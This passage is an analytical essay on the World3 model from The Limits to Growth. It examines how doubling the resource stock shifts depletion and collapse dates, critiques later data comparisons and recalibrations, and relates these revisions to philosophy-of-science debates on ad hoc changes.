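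The following calculation is not in any of the three books, but it uses the figures that Meadows and colleagues gave in 1992 for Scenario 1. In 1990, 0.8 trillion units remain, enough for 110 years at that year's rate of use, so the world uses about 7.3 billion units a year. Use doubles over the next 30 years, which is growth of 2.3 percent a year.

The formula behind the exponential index in the 1972 table of reserves also gives the lifetime of this stock. With S for the remaining stock, R for the current yearly use and g for the growth rate, it reads

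T = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gS ÷ R)

The physicist Bartlett (1978) derives the formula step by step in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*. He thought few political or business leaders knew it, and repeated a remark that it was the best-kept scientific secret of the century. But Meadows and colleagues had printed it six years earlier.

In the example, S ÷ R is 110 years and g is 0.0231, so T is ln(3.54) ÷ 0.0231, or about 55 years, and the stock would run out in about 2045. Adding 1 trillion units raises S ÷ R to 247.5 years and T to about 82 years, which moves the date to about 2072. The stock is 2.25 times as large but lasts only one and a half times as long.

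The second trillion lasts less than 28 years because use is already high when the world starts on it. By 2045 the world uses about 26 billion units a year, three and a half times as much as in 1990, and use is still growing. At the 1990 rate the extra trillion would last 137 years. The world uses 315 billion units in the 30 years from 1990, 630 billion in the next 30 and 1,260 billion in the 30 after that, so use in each period exceeds the total for all the earlier ones.

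The gain is much larger if use grows slowly or falls:

| Yearly change in use from 1990 | Years until 0.8 trillion runs out | Years until 1.8 trillion runs out |
|---|---|---|
| +4% | 42 | 60 |
| +2.3% (the example) | 55 | 82 |
| +1% | 74 | 125 |
| 0 | 110 | 248 |
| −0.5% | 160 | never |
| −1% | never | never |

Bartlett notes that the formula also works for falling use, provided the number inside the logarithm stays positive. If use falls fast enough to make that number zero or negative, the stock never runs out. This requires use to fall by at least 0.9 percent a year from 1990 with the original stock, and by at least 0.4 percent with the doubled stock.

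World3 requires faster cuts in use than avoiding exhaustion alone would, because extraction costs rise long before the stock is empty. To keep costs low forever on the original extraction-cost curve, the world would have to cut its use by 3.6 percent a year with the original stock, or by 1.2 percent a year with the doubled one. The extra trillion therefore makes little difference in Scenario 2, where use keeps growing, but a large difference in Scenario 9, where use falls.

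Assuming steady growth probably overstates resource use late in the century. At 2.3 percent a year, use reaches 49 billion units in 2072, or about six units for each of 8 billion people. World3's original curve levels off at seven units per person, and the 1992 revision lowered that curve. In a full run, growth in use would therefore slow before 2072 even without scarcity, and the second trillion would last somewhat longer than the formula gives.

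### Running out and declining

The years 2045 and 2072 are when the resource would run out, but World3's economy declines well before then, once extraction costs rise. The formula assumes that use grows at a constant rate until the last unit is gone, then stops. Bartlett defended this assumption by arguing that constant growth was the aim of the economic system. But an economy that aims for constant growth may not achieve it when its mines become expensive to work.

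The same calculation dates the steps on the way. The last column uses the cheaper extraction-cost curve that the 2004 edition switches on in 2002:

| Event, if use keeps growing by 2.3% a year | Original stock | Doubled stock, original curve | Doubled stock, cheaper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction costs start to rise | 2011 | 2036 | 2063 |
| Extraction takes 20% of industrial capital | 2025 | 2052 | 2069 |
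| Last unit used | 2045 | 2072 | 2072 |

For the original stock, these dates are a few years later than the ones worked out earlier for the 1972 run, which assumed that use grows 4 percent a year.

The cheaper curve does not change the exhaustion date, because it adds no material. It delays the first rise in costs by 27 years, so the simulated society has 9 years instead of 36 to respond to rising costs before exhaustion.

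In the model, the stock never runs out completely. As extraction absorbs more capital, output per person falls, and resource use per person falls with it, so the stock shrinks more and more slowly. Chromium use in the separate 1972 model also peaked and then declined, so the metal lasted 125 years instead of the 95 that the formula gives. The formula's date therefore falls after the trouble starts but before mining ends.

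### Why the record up to 2004 fits both stocks

The initial stock affects the rest of World3 only through the fraction remaining, and the fraction remaining matters only once it drops below 0.6. Here are the fractions from the example, with the share of industrial capital that the original curve assigns to extraction:

| Year | Fraction remaining, original stock | Fraction remaining, doubled stock | Extraction share, original stock | Extraction share, doubled stock |
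|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 5% | 5% |
| 2004 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 5% | 5% |
| 2011 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 5% | 5% |
| 2020 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 11% | 5% |

Until about 2011 the two runs differ only in the resource line, with population, food, industrial output, services and pollution identical in every year. Even perfect statistics on all five up to 2004 could not have shown which stock was closer to the truth. Figures for resource use would not have helped either, because use depends on income and population, not on how much is left.

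This affects attempts to fit the model to data. In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) adjusted World3's parameters to match historical data, and the size of their final stock depended on the value they started from.

By 2020 the runs differ. The table's 11 percent for the original stock is probably too low, because the figures Meadows and colleagues gave for 2020 imply about 16 percent. The full run evidently uses resources somewhat faster than steady growth would. In the doubled-stock run the share is still 5 percent on both the original curve and the cheaper one.

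The matching real-world measure would be the share of the world's industrial capital that companies use to find, extract and refine fuels and minerals. In the reference run, this share doubles or triples in about a decade, a rise that should be visible even in poor statistics. To match the run, the share would also have to stay high, because companies invest heavily in mines and wells for a few years when commodity prices are high and cut back when they fall.

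A physical substitute is the energy return on investment of oil, the energy that oil delivers divided by the energy spent to obtain it. Nebel and colleagues treat its steady decline as a sign that fossil fuels are gradually running down. If energy stands in for capital, as it does in the chart that the 2004 edition uses to support its curve, an extraction share of 5 percent corresponds to a return of 20 to 1, and 11 percent to about 9 to 1. But oil is only one material in World3's single stock. A falling return on oil shows that oil is getting harder to obtain, but it is weak evidence about iron, copper or coal.

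Low costs would also be weaker evidence than high ones. If the extraction share had still been 5 percent in 2020, the original stock and the original curve could not both be right, but a stock of 2 trillion units would fit no better than one of 3 trillion or 10 trillion. It would also be unclear which assumption had failed, because the original stock with the cheaper curve and the doubled stock with the original curve both let the world use 800 billion units before costs rise. On the example's growth path, both predict the first increase in 2036. The date when costs start to rise can show how much cheap material there was, but not how much material there was in total.

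### Pollution in place of scarcity

In the 2004 version of Scenario 2, the larger stock and lower cost curve together delay the rise in extraction costs by about 50 years, from 2011 to 2063. Industry grows for only about 20 years longer, so something other than extraction costs must end its growth. Wolfram attributes the end of growth in this run to extraction costs, but the settings on the same page do not support that. The extraction share stays at 5 percent until four-fifths of the stock is gone. Meadows and colleagues blamed pollution, which fits the settings better.

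In World3, persistent pollution, meaning pollution that lasts for years and spreads worldwide, comes from industry and from farm chemicals. The industrial part depends directly on resource use:

industrial pollution = resource use × 0.02 × 0.1 × 10

The 0.02 is the share of materials that are persistent, the 0.1 is the share of those that escape into the environment, and the 10 is an index of how toxic they are. Each billion units of resources used therefore produces 20 million units of pollution. At the 1990 rate of use, industry releases about 145 million units a year, slightly more than the model's total of 136 million in the environment in 1970. The extra trillion units of resources can add 20 billion units of pollution, almost 150 times the 1970 total. In the reference run, scarcity limits pollution as well as industry, and doubling the stock removes that limit.

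In the model, pollution takes 20 years on average to reach the places where it does harm, so the pollution damage in 2040 comes from what factories released around 2020. Meadows and colleagues illustrated such delays in 1972 with a separate model of the insecticide DDT. They assumed the world would phase out DDT gradually between 1970 and 2000. The simulated amount in fish kept rising for more than ten years after use began to fall, and returned to its 1970 level only in 1995.

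Delay alone does not cause the crisis. In 1970 the environment absorbs half of any pollution within a year and a half. If it kept absorbing pollution that quickly, industrial pollution on the example's growth path would reach four or five times the 1970 level of all pollution in 2040, and about seven times in 2060. Even if farm chemicals added as much again, the total in 2060 would be about 14 times the 1970 level. The Limits to Growth assumed that ten times as much pollution as in 1970 would have almost no effect on how long people live, and that a hundred times as much would have a great effect.

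The sudden jump in the death rate in the doubled-stock run therefore also requires the assumption that absorption slows as pollution accumulates. Pollution then stays in the environment longer, so the total grows faster and absorption slows further. This assumption is reasonable for some pollutants, but nobody had measured it for the world as a whole. The Limits to Growth itself says that there was almost no knowledge of where the upper limits to pollution lay, and that there were few global data on how pollution affects life expectancy. Doubling the stock thus replaces a resource limit of unknown size with a pollution limit whose size is also unknown.

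Farmland in the model is more sensitive to pollution than people are. Its natural fertility starts at 600 kilograms of food per hectare a year, and by 1995 pollution has reduced this only to 563. As pollution builds up, fertility falls faster and food production falls too. In response, the economy spends more of its industrial output on farming, including on fertilizer and pesticides, which add to the pollution. This extra spending also reduces investment in industry.

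In the earlier example of $300 of industrial capital, with extraction at 5 percent, investment no longer covers wear and tear once agriculture takes more than about 24 percent of output. Agriculture takes only 20 percent when food per person is half its normal level, so pollution must cut food per person to well below half of normal before it makes industry shrink by this route alone. In the 1972 run, resource costs had also started to rise by then, because the model did not yet include cheaper extraction, and the two pressures worked together.

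In one 1972 run, Meadows and colleagues combined a doubled resource stock with large-scale recycling. Resource shortages disappeared, and industry, food and services rose slightly higher than before. Pollution still ended the growth, and population fell more suddenly, to a lower level. The team concluded that "unlimited" resources did not seem to be the key to sustaining growth. But they had assumed that pollution per unit of output stayed the same, although they accepted that recycling would certainly reduce solid waste and some toxic metals. Some of the collapse therefore comes from leaving out a benefit of the technology the run was meant to test.

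Herrington describes the pollution that ends growth in the doubled-stock run as an approximation of climate change, but it is a loose one. Carbon dioxide stays in the air far longer than World3's pollution, which loses half its amount in a year and a half. It also does its harm by warming the planet, while World3's pollution harms soil and people directly. Both come from burning and processing materials and both act after a delay, so the general sequence is similar. But even if carbon dioxide data matched the model's pollution curve well, that would not show that the model has the right damage or the right dates.

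## Comparisons with data and recalibrations since 2008

Since 2008 researchers have checked World3 against data in two ways. Some compare an unchanged published run with later data. Others adjust the model's parameters until its output fits the data, then examine what the adjusted model projects. A comparison can show that a run was wrong, but a recalibration mostly shows how flexible the model is, because the fit has already used the data that could have tested it.

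The reference run and the run with a doubled resource stock do not diverge until about 2011. Most of the data in these studies come from before then, so only the last few points in each series help show how large the stock is.

### The published runs against the record

Graham Turner, then at Australia's national science agency, made the first full comparison in *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (2008). He compared data from 1970 to 2000 with three unrevised runs from the 1972 book: the reference run, a run with ample resources and new technology in every sector, and the stabilized world. He did not test the doubled-stock run. He left out data from before 1970 because the modelers had used those years to set the parameters.

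In *Update to Limits to Growth*, Herrington (2021) repeated the comparison with World3-03 and the data available in 2019. She used Scenarios 1, 2, 6 and 9 of the 2004 book (the reference run, the doubled-stock run, a high-technology run and a stabilized world). Her article condenses a master's thesis she wrote under the name Branderhorst. Turner directed the thesis, so her comparison and his share their methods.

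Few of World3's variables exist in official statistics, so both researchers needed stand-ins:

| Variable in World3 | Turner's data | Herrington's data |
|---|---|---|
| Population, births, deaths | UN figures | UN and World Bank figures |
| Food per person | Food energy supply | Food energy supply |
| Industrial output per person | Index of industrial production | The same index; investment in buildings, machinery and infrastructure |
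| Services per person | Electricity use; literacy | Schooling; spending on education and on health |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide; plastic production |
| Resources remaining | Fossil and nuclear fuels | Fossil fuels; 21 metals |
| Welfare and ecological footprint | Not in the 1972 model | UN Human Development Index; published footprint accounts |

Where the units differ, they scaled the data to match the model in a starting year, usually 1970 for Turner and 1990 for Herrington. For those variables, the test is whether the model grows at the right pace, not whether its level is right. They then used the same measures of fit:

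value gap = (model − data) ÷ data

growth gap = (model's recent change − actual change) ÷ actual change

normalized error = √(average of (model − data)²) ÷ average of data

Turner treated a gap between model and data as a real discrepancy if it exceeded 20 percent in value or 50 percent in growth. Herrington adopted the same limits, with 20 percent for the normalized error.

In 2000, the last year Turner compared, the reference run matched world population almost exactly. Its industrial output per person was 5 percent too high, its food per person 5 percent too low and its pollution 15 percent too high. The technology run had twice the actual food per person, and the stabilized world run had a quarter fewer people than the actual world. Turner concluded that the world was following the reference run. He argued that the match partly validates the model, because its parts are so tightly connected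 that an error in one would spread to the others.

Turner's own results weaken this argument. The model's death rate in 2000 was 40 percent too high and its birth rate 15 percent too high, and its population figure was right because these errors cancelled. Smooth growth is also easy to match. The world had about 3.7 billion people in 1970 and was adding some 75 million a year. Adding 75 million every year until 2000 gives 5.95 billion, within about 3 percent of the actual figure. Neither researcher compared World3 with such a simple rule. Turner did show that the two alternative runs were wrong, but those runs assumed policies that nobody had adopted, so, as he wrote, the comparison tests the scenarios as much as the model.

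Turner updated the comparison in 2012 and 2014, again using the 1972 runs, and again found the reference run closest to the data. In the 2012 update he also linked the causes of the simulated collapse to the debate about when oil production would peak.

### How the closest run changed

Herrington expected to confirm Turner's finding and did not. She counted how often each run came closest to the data, over ten variables. When runs tied, each of them scored a point. Her thesis, Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, also applies the count to the 1972 runs and sets the result beside Turner's last update:

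| Comparison | Reference run | Doubled stock | High technology | Stabilized world | No run close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's 2014 update, 1972 runs | 6 | Not tested | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Branderhorst, 1972 runs | 3 | Not tested | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Herrington, 2004 runs | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The counts in the last row do not clearly show that the world has moved from the reference run to the doubled-stock run, although many readers take that as the finding. Herrington warned that the runs had barely separated by the end of her data, and that a few more years could change the order. The doubled-stock and high-technology runs hardly differ before 2020, so they often scored together.

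The count also doesn't reflect how large the errors are. In the middle row, the high-technology run of 1972 has the highest count, four variables, although it overstates food per person by 67 percent and industrial output by between 66 and 107 percent. The reference run's industrial output is never off by more than 12 percent, and the reference run is still the best of that set by overall size of error.

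Herrington's rule required a growth gap within 50 percent. For industrial output, the gap was 64 percent in the doubled-stock run and 62 percent in the high-technology run, but she counted both because their values were close to the data and the growth gap is a sensitive measure. Under the strict rule, their scores would fall to 5 and 6. The exception was reasonable and she disclosed it, but it concerns the variable that reacts most directly to the size of the resource stock.

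Only one of her four runs, Scenario 1, has the original stock. Scenarios 2, 6 and 9 all start with 2 trillion units. Only Scenarios 1 and 2 differ in stock with nearly everything else equal. Scenario 2 also has a lower extraction-cost curve, but that had no effect within the period of her data.

At the latest data point, food per person was falling and the death rate was rising in all four scenarios, while in the real world food per person was rising and the death rate was not. These errors occur in every run regardless of its resource stock, so changing the stock does not remove them.

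### How much is left in the ground

The fraction of resources remaining should distinguish the two stocks better than anything else, since it differs between them from the first year. Calculating it requires the amount people have used, which production statistics give fairly accurately, and the original amount, which is an estimate.

Turner assumed that metals would not run short, because many are abundant and others have substitutes, so he looked only at energy. He chose a low and a high figure for the original amount, in exajoules (EJ). One exajoule is the energy in about 160 million barrels of oil. The low figure, 60,000 EJ, is the sum of roughly 10,000 EJ each from conventional oil, conventional gas, unconventional oil, unconventional gas, high-quality coal and nuclear fuel for ordinary reactors. The high figure, 150,000 EJ, is the middle of the range of estimates for all coal. He meant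 the wide range to be a demanding test that the book's critics could accept.

In 2000, 76 percent of the resource remained under the low estimate of the initial stock and 91 percent under the high one. About 14,000 EJ had been used in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from that estimate. The reference run had about 72 percent left that year, slightly below the range. It was also depleting its stock much faster, with a growth gap of 80 to 415 percent.

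Turner's article is inconsistent on this point. He writes in one sentence that the range of the data encloses all the model runs, but in the next paragraph he puts even the low figure about 5 percent above the reference run. His table matches the second statement.

By 2000 the reference run has used about 0.28 trillion of World3's resource units. If that is 24 percent of the total, as on the low energy figure in his range, the total is about 1.2 trillion; if it is 9 percent, the total is about 3.1 trillion. So the data in the study that did most to revive the reference run suggest a stock somewhat larger than the one in that run, and possibly three times as large.

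Herrington updated Turner's two energy figures and added another pair of fossil-fuel estimates and one for metals. She reported that these data could not distinguish between her four scenarios. She explained that the reference run and the doubled-stock run "show the same curve", because both start at 1 in 1900 and differ only in the amount of resources.

That cannot be right, because two worlds that use the same amount of material lose different fractions if one started with twice as much. The curve she labeled as the reference run's also appears to be that of the doubled stock. Her thesis gives the gaps between model and data, and the levels can be calculated from these because Turner's two energy figures share the same record of fuel use. By the end of her series, around 2017, people had burned about 22,000 EJ and the World3-03 curve stood at about 0.72. The 2004 book puts Scenario 1 at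 a little over 0.7 in 2000, so that scenario's curve cannot still have been there 17 years later.

The thesis contains the missing comparison in an appendix, where Branderhorst compares the 1972 reference run with the same data. That run really does start with a trillion units, and it comes out between 27 and 45 percent below every one of the resource series. Working back in the same way gives these fractions remaining:

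| | 2000 | About 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| World3, original stock | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Energy data, low estimate | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| World3, doubled stock | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Energy data, high estimate | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The original stock lies below the range in both years, and well below it by 2017, while the doubled stock lies inside the range. The range around 2017 corresponds to a stock of about 1.5 to 3.6 trillion in World3's units. If Herrington had used the right curve, the reference run would probably have lost one of its four points.

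This is evidence for a larger stock, but it is weaker than it looks in the table. Turner gave his low estimate a margin of 30 percent either way. At the bottom of that margin, 42,000 EJ, about 47 percent would remain in 2017, the same as in World3 with the original stock. The figures also cover only energy, while the model's stock includes every metal as well.

The metals series does not fill this gap, because it adds up production and resources for 21 metals by weight, and iron makes up around nine-tenths of world metal production. The world could use up all its copper, tin and silver with almost no effect on the total. Like the single stock in World3, this method assumes that one metal can replace any other.

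The range also leaves the date of trouble very uncertain. People now burn about 500 EJ of fossil fuel a year. If that rate continues, the low estimate implies that the fraction remaining falls to 0.6, where the original curve starts to rise, in about 2021, and to 0.5 in the early 2030s. Turner likewise expected a noticeable increase in extraction costs in about 2030 on the low estimate. On the high estimate, the fraction stays above 0.6 until the 2090s.

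### Fitting the model to the record

Pasqualino and colleagues (2015) published the earliest of the recalibrations. They started from Scenario 2, the doubled-stock run, and adjusted World3-03 to data for 1995 to 2012 on industrial output, service output, population, birth rate, life expectancy and arable land. They left out resources and pollution, which they thought were hard to assess with available data, and kept the doubled resource stock. Herrington summarizes their result as a world that had invested more in reducing pollution, in food productivity and in services than Scenario 2 assumes. They called their work a description of the present state of the world and did not run the adjusted model past 2012, so it gives no new date for any peak.

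Nebel and colleagues went further in 2023 and varied 35 parameters, including the resource stock. They compared eight of the model's outputs with about 50 years of data, or 30 for services. Their program adjusted one parameter at a time, trying 60 values between 0.5 and 1.5 times the current one and keeping the value that gave the lowest total error. It cycled through the parameters until the error stopped falling. The final total error was 18 percent lower than in the reference run, but the fit was worse for food, resources and human welfare.

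The search began at the doubled resource stock and ended at 1.3 trillion units. When the researchers started it at 1 trillion, it ended slightly below 1 trillion, and when they started it at half a trillion, it climbed back to about 1 trillion. The recalibrated run still collapses between 2024 and 2030 because of resource depletion. Food production and population peak higher and a few years later than in the reference run, while industrial output peaks higher but slightly earlier. Pollution peaks about 50 years later. The article is inconsistent about the height of the pollution peak, which it describes as higher in one passage and lower in two others.

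On the growth path used earlier to date the runs, the modest change to a stock of 1.3 trillion delays the first rise in extraction costs from 2011 to about 2020.

Several of the new parameter values look doubtful:

| Parameter | Old value | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of industrial capital | 2 years (as printed) | 15.2 years |
| Delay before pollution does harm | 20 years | 116 years |
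| Time to develop urban and industrial land | 10 years | 0.5 years |
| Time to notice a food shortage | 2 years | 0.6 years |
| Share of working-age people in the labor force | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Potential farmland | 3.2 billion hectares | 4.2 billion hectares |
| Initial resource stock | 1 trillion units | 1.3 trillion units |

Nebel and colleagues report that the lifetime of industrial capital changed more than any other parameter in their recalibration, by 662 percent. This figure seems to be calculated from a mistaken starting value of 2 years. World3 uses 14 years, and measured from there the change is only 9 percent. A 2-year lifetime could not have produced the reference run. Half of all industrial capital would wear out each year, while a year's output is worth at most a third of that capital, so industry would shrink from the start.

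The labor figure is also impossible, because it puts more people in the labor force than there are people of working age. The program had no rule against this, and the value reduced the error. When a search with many free parameters returns an impossible value, its other values, including the resource stock, deserve less trust too.

The pollution delay affects the study's main conclusion. Nebel and colleagues used carbon dioxide to represent all persistent pollution. With the delay lengthened from 20 years to more than a century, the pollution crisis no longer comes in time to end growth, which leaves resources as the cause of the collapse. The researchers acknowledged that the choice of carbon dioxide may explain the shift, and wrote that it is not entirely clear whether resources or pollution would cause a real collapse.

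They also scored the published runs, as Turner and Herrington had, and got the opposite order from Herrington. The reference run had a total error of 0.332 and the doubled-stock run 0.347. The difference is less than 5 percent and depends on how one weights the parts:

| Normalized error | Reference run | Doubled-stock run |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | 0.81 | 1.55 |
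| Food per person | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| Pollution | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Resources | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Services | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| Human welfare | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.46 | 0.33 |

These errors are much larger than Turner's because the researchers compared yearly growth rates, not levels, for industry, food, pollution, resources and services. Growth rates vary a lot from year to year, and dividing by a small average makes the errors larger still. After weighting, those five variables account for about 85 percent of the reference run's total error, although the researchers gave most of them low weights because the data are poor. Population, the best measured and most heavily weighted variable, accounts for less than 1 percent.

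The resources row compares growth in the model's resource use with growth in fossil fuel consumption. Resource use in the model does not respond directly to scarcity, so the comparison can provide evidence about the resource stock only indirectly, after scarcity has slowed industry.

Nebel and colleagues tried two other sets of weights and kept their own because the others gave a higher total error. That is a weak reason, since totals calculated with different weights are not directly comparable. Their finding that every fit they tried still ends in overshoot and collapse is more robust, though it is more about the model than the world.

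The most recent recalibration is *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models* (Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard, June 2026). They rewrote World3 so that a computer can calculate how each of 54 constants affects the total error, then adjusted all the constants at once, which is much more efficient than changing one at a time. They fitted the model to 22 data series for 1960 to 2020 and repeated the search from 15 starting points. The best result had an error of 0.803, compared with 0.826 for a single search that began at the reference run's constants. Quite different sets of constants therefore fit the record almost equally well, which is a reason for caution about any one set.

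Fourteen of the 22 series used by Costa-Alves and colleagues describe population, so their recalibration mostly fits the model to births, deaths and ages. It reproduces total population and life expectancy to within about 5 or 6 percent. The capital sector fits less well. After the 2000s, industrial output per person rises more slowly in the model than GDP per worker, the series used for comparison. GDP includes services, so the comparison is not quite fair to the model. Costa-Alves and colleagues attribute the slower growth to a missing mechanism, because World3 has a fixed capital-output ratio and does not generate productivity growth itself. Nordhaus made much the same criticism about technology in 1973 and 1992.

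The study left the resource sector out of the fit. Proved reserves grew over the period, while World3's stock can only fall, so no choice of constants could make the two agree. The study instead set the initial stock from the last entry in the reserve data. This repeats the 1972 book's confusion of known reserves with everything in the ground, so the study cannot help decide whether 1 trillion or 2 trillion units is the better figure.

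| | Data used in the fit | Initial resource stock | Data held back for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasqualino and colleagues | 6 series, 1995–2012 | Doubled stock, kept | None |
| Nebel and colleagues | 8 series, about 50 years | Fitted, 1.3 trillion | None |
| Costa-Alves and colleagues | 22 series, 1960–2020 | Set from proved reserves | None |

A researcher could easily have fitted the parameters to the years up to 2000, run the model forward and checked whether the fitted stock predicted the next two decades better than the published values. If it had, the 1.3 trillion would have some support beyond its fit to the data used to choose it.

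Blog posts have presented some of these results as newer than they are. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* reproduces the main graph from Nebel and colleagues with additions, so it is not independent evidence. *Limits to Growth Update* reports that a more recent evaluation of the 1972 report found the direction right but the timing later and the change more gradual. This secondhand summary is weak evidence, though the finding is close to what the resource data above suggest.

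### The record since 2011

After 2011, industrial output per person should slow and then fall in the reference run but keep rising for some years in the doubled-stock run. Herrington's two measures of industrial output support different runs.

Measured by the index of industrial production, actual output per person at the end of her data was growing about ten times as fast as in the reference run, where growth had almost stopped, and less than a third as fast as in the doubled-stock run. The reference run is closer in terms of the absolute difference in growth rates. Measured by investment in buildings, machinery and infrastructure, actual output per person was growing almost three times as fast as in the doubled-stock run, but it was already falling in the reference run, so the doubled-stock run is closer.

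Most of the disagreement between the two studies comes from how they measured industrial output. Herrington found that the doubled-stock run fit industrial output best, based on the investment series. Nebel and colleagues used only the production index, and in their scores the doubled-stock run fits industrial output worse than any other variable. Neither measure is clearly the right one. The index covers manufacturing, mining and energy, which is close to World3's definition of industry. Investment is closer to the role of industrial output in the model, where it builds the capital for farms and services.

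The production index is also the main evidence for a resource stock near the original size. None of the searches by Nebel and colleagues ended close to 2 trillion units, whatever the starting point, which supports a smaller figure. But World3 has few ways to slow industry down. It leaves out financial crises, pandemics and shifts in spending from goods to services, and the index fell in both 2008 and 2020. A program fitting the model to a slowdown with such causes can match it by making resources scarcer. The researchers also took recent falls in education and human welfare as possible signs of limits, but those falls began in 2019 and 2021, and the pandemic is the more obvious cause.

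The pollution data cannot settle the matter either, because the two proxies disagree and the runs had not yet separated on this variable when Herrington's data ended. The model is 59 percent above the carbon dioxide data and 20 percent below the plastics data. The carbon dioxide measure also depends on the baseline. Turner subtracted 300 parts per million as the level of 1900, which makes pollution grow 2.7-fold from 1970 to 2000. With the 297 that Herrington subtracted, the same measurements give about 2.5-fold growth.

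By the early 2020s the production index showed slower growth but no turning point, as Nebel and colleagues acknowledged, and the energy data put the original stock at or below the bottom of the plausible range. This evidence most firmly suggests that the original stock of 1 trillion, combined with the original cost curve, is too small or produces a turning point too early. It does not establish that 2 trillion is right, because 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion fit the record about as well.

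None of these five studies compared the model with data on the share of industrial capital that goes to obtaining resources, which would be the most decisive test. Turner's and Herrington's variables follow the graphs in the books, which do not show this share, and the recalibrations used much the same variables. The share could be estimated by dividing worldwide investment in mines, wells and refineries by all industrial investment. The estimate would be rough, but probably no rougher than literacy as a measure of services or plastic as a measure of pollution.

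In the recalibrated run of Nebel and colleagues, industry, food and population start to fall in quick succession between 2024 and 2030. This prediction can soon be tested against data from those years, which the fit did not use.

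## How to tell a repair from an evasion

When researchers change a model after a failed prediction, they usually call the change a correction, while critics often call it an excuse. Philosophers of science have argued about the difference for more than a century. Most of their examples come from physics and astronomy, where tests are cleaner than in a model of the whole world, but their arguments also apply to changes in an assumed resource stock.

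### Which assumption failed

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. To get from a theory to a prediction, a physicist also needs assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and the other forces at work. If H is the theory, A1 to An are the other assumptions and O is the predicted observation, a failed test has this form:

if H, A1, A2 … and An are all true, then O happens

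O does not happen

so at least one of H, A1, A2 … and An is false

Logic doesn't show which assumption is wrong, and Duhem thought physicists had to rely on good sense to find it. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they are willing to change enough others. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis.

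Suppose real industrial output keeps rising in a year when it falls in World3's reference run. The assumed initial stock of a trillion resource units could be wrong, but so could the extraction-cost curve, the capital-output ratio or the statistics used as a proxy for industrial output. Because the mismatch doesn't show which is wrong, it is reasonable to suspect an input. But a modeler could use the same reasoning to blame inputs forever and never question the structure, so there has to be another criterion for which changes are acceptable.

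In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper accepted that anyone can rescue a theory by adding an assumption, but asked scientists to do so only if the addition makes the theory easier to test. His example of a bad addition came from the search for the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. In 1887 Michelson and Morley found no sign of the earth's motion through it. FitzGerald and Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink in the direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Popper objected that this explained the failure but predicted nothing else.

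Popper was wrong about the example. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that shrinkage alone has a further consequence. An instrument with arms of unequal length should show a shift as the earth's speed changes during the year. Kennedy and Thorndike had run that experiment in 1932 and found no shift. So the addition was testable and had already failed, and Popper conceded that changes can be ad hoc to a greater or lesser degree. Even a careful critic can miss a change's new consequences.

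### Neptune and Vulcan

Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, argued in 1970 that one should judge a series of revisions instead of a single change. He thought it was normal for scientists to protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it. A series is progressive if new versions predict things that the old ones did not and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if each version only catches up with facts already known.

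The discovery of Neptune shows a progressive change at work. By the mid-1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes from where Newton's law put it, or roughly a fifteenth of the width of the full moon. Astronomers could have blamed the law, the old observations or the list of known planets. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris kept the law and added a planet. He calculated where it had to be and wrote to the Berlin observatory, where Johann Galle found it on 23 September 1846, within one degree of the predicted place. (John Couch Adams had made a similar calculation in England.)

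Le Verrier predicted Neptune's direction much more accurately than its distance or mass. He put it about 36 times as far from the sun as the earth is, when the true figure is 30, and gave it about twice its real mass. The telescope confirmed that the planet existed, but not those values. A modeler whose revised forecast comes true should be equally careful about which of the revised numbers that success supports.

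In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same repair on Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun was moving by 38 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law predicted, and he proposed unseen matter, perhaps a planet, inside the orbit. Astronomers looked for the planet, which they named Vulcan, for decades. Several reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the whole discrepancy without extra matter. Adding Vulcan was as legitimate as adding Neptune, since astronomers could test both proposals by looking in a predicted place, but this time the error was in Newton's law.

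The philosopher Paul Feyerabend pointed out that Lakatos's standard sets no time limit, so a degenerating series might always recover later. Lakatos accepted this and allowed scientists to stay with a losing theory, provided that everybody kept a public record of its successes and failures.

John Worrall, a student of Lakatos, asked the narrower question of when evidence counts in a theory's favor. In his view, it depends on whether the theorist used the evidence to build the theory, not on when the evidence was found. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein explained it in 1915, but he had no adjustable constant to fit to it, so the old observation supported his theory.

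Worrall also distinguished a general theory from the specific version produced by fitting it to data. He argued that the data support the specific version only for people who already accept the general theory, and that they don't support the general theory itself. On this view, if fitting World3 to the record gives 1.3 trillion units, the fit may be evidence for that figure for someone who already accepts World3, but it isn't evidence for World3.

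### Tests in system dynamics

In 1980 Jay Forrester, whose method World3 uses, and Peter Senge set out 17 tests for such models. According to Balderstone's *Increasing User Confidence in System Dynamics Models*, they defined testing as comparing a model with reality "for the purpose of corroborating or refuting the model". Five of the tests concern structure, such as whether each parameter corresponds to something real and whether the equations still make sense under extreme conditions. Eight concern behavior, including whether the model reproduces the past and predicts the future. Four concern policy, such as whether the advice changes when uncertain numbers change.

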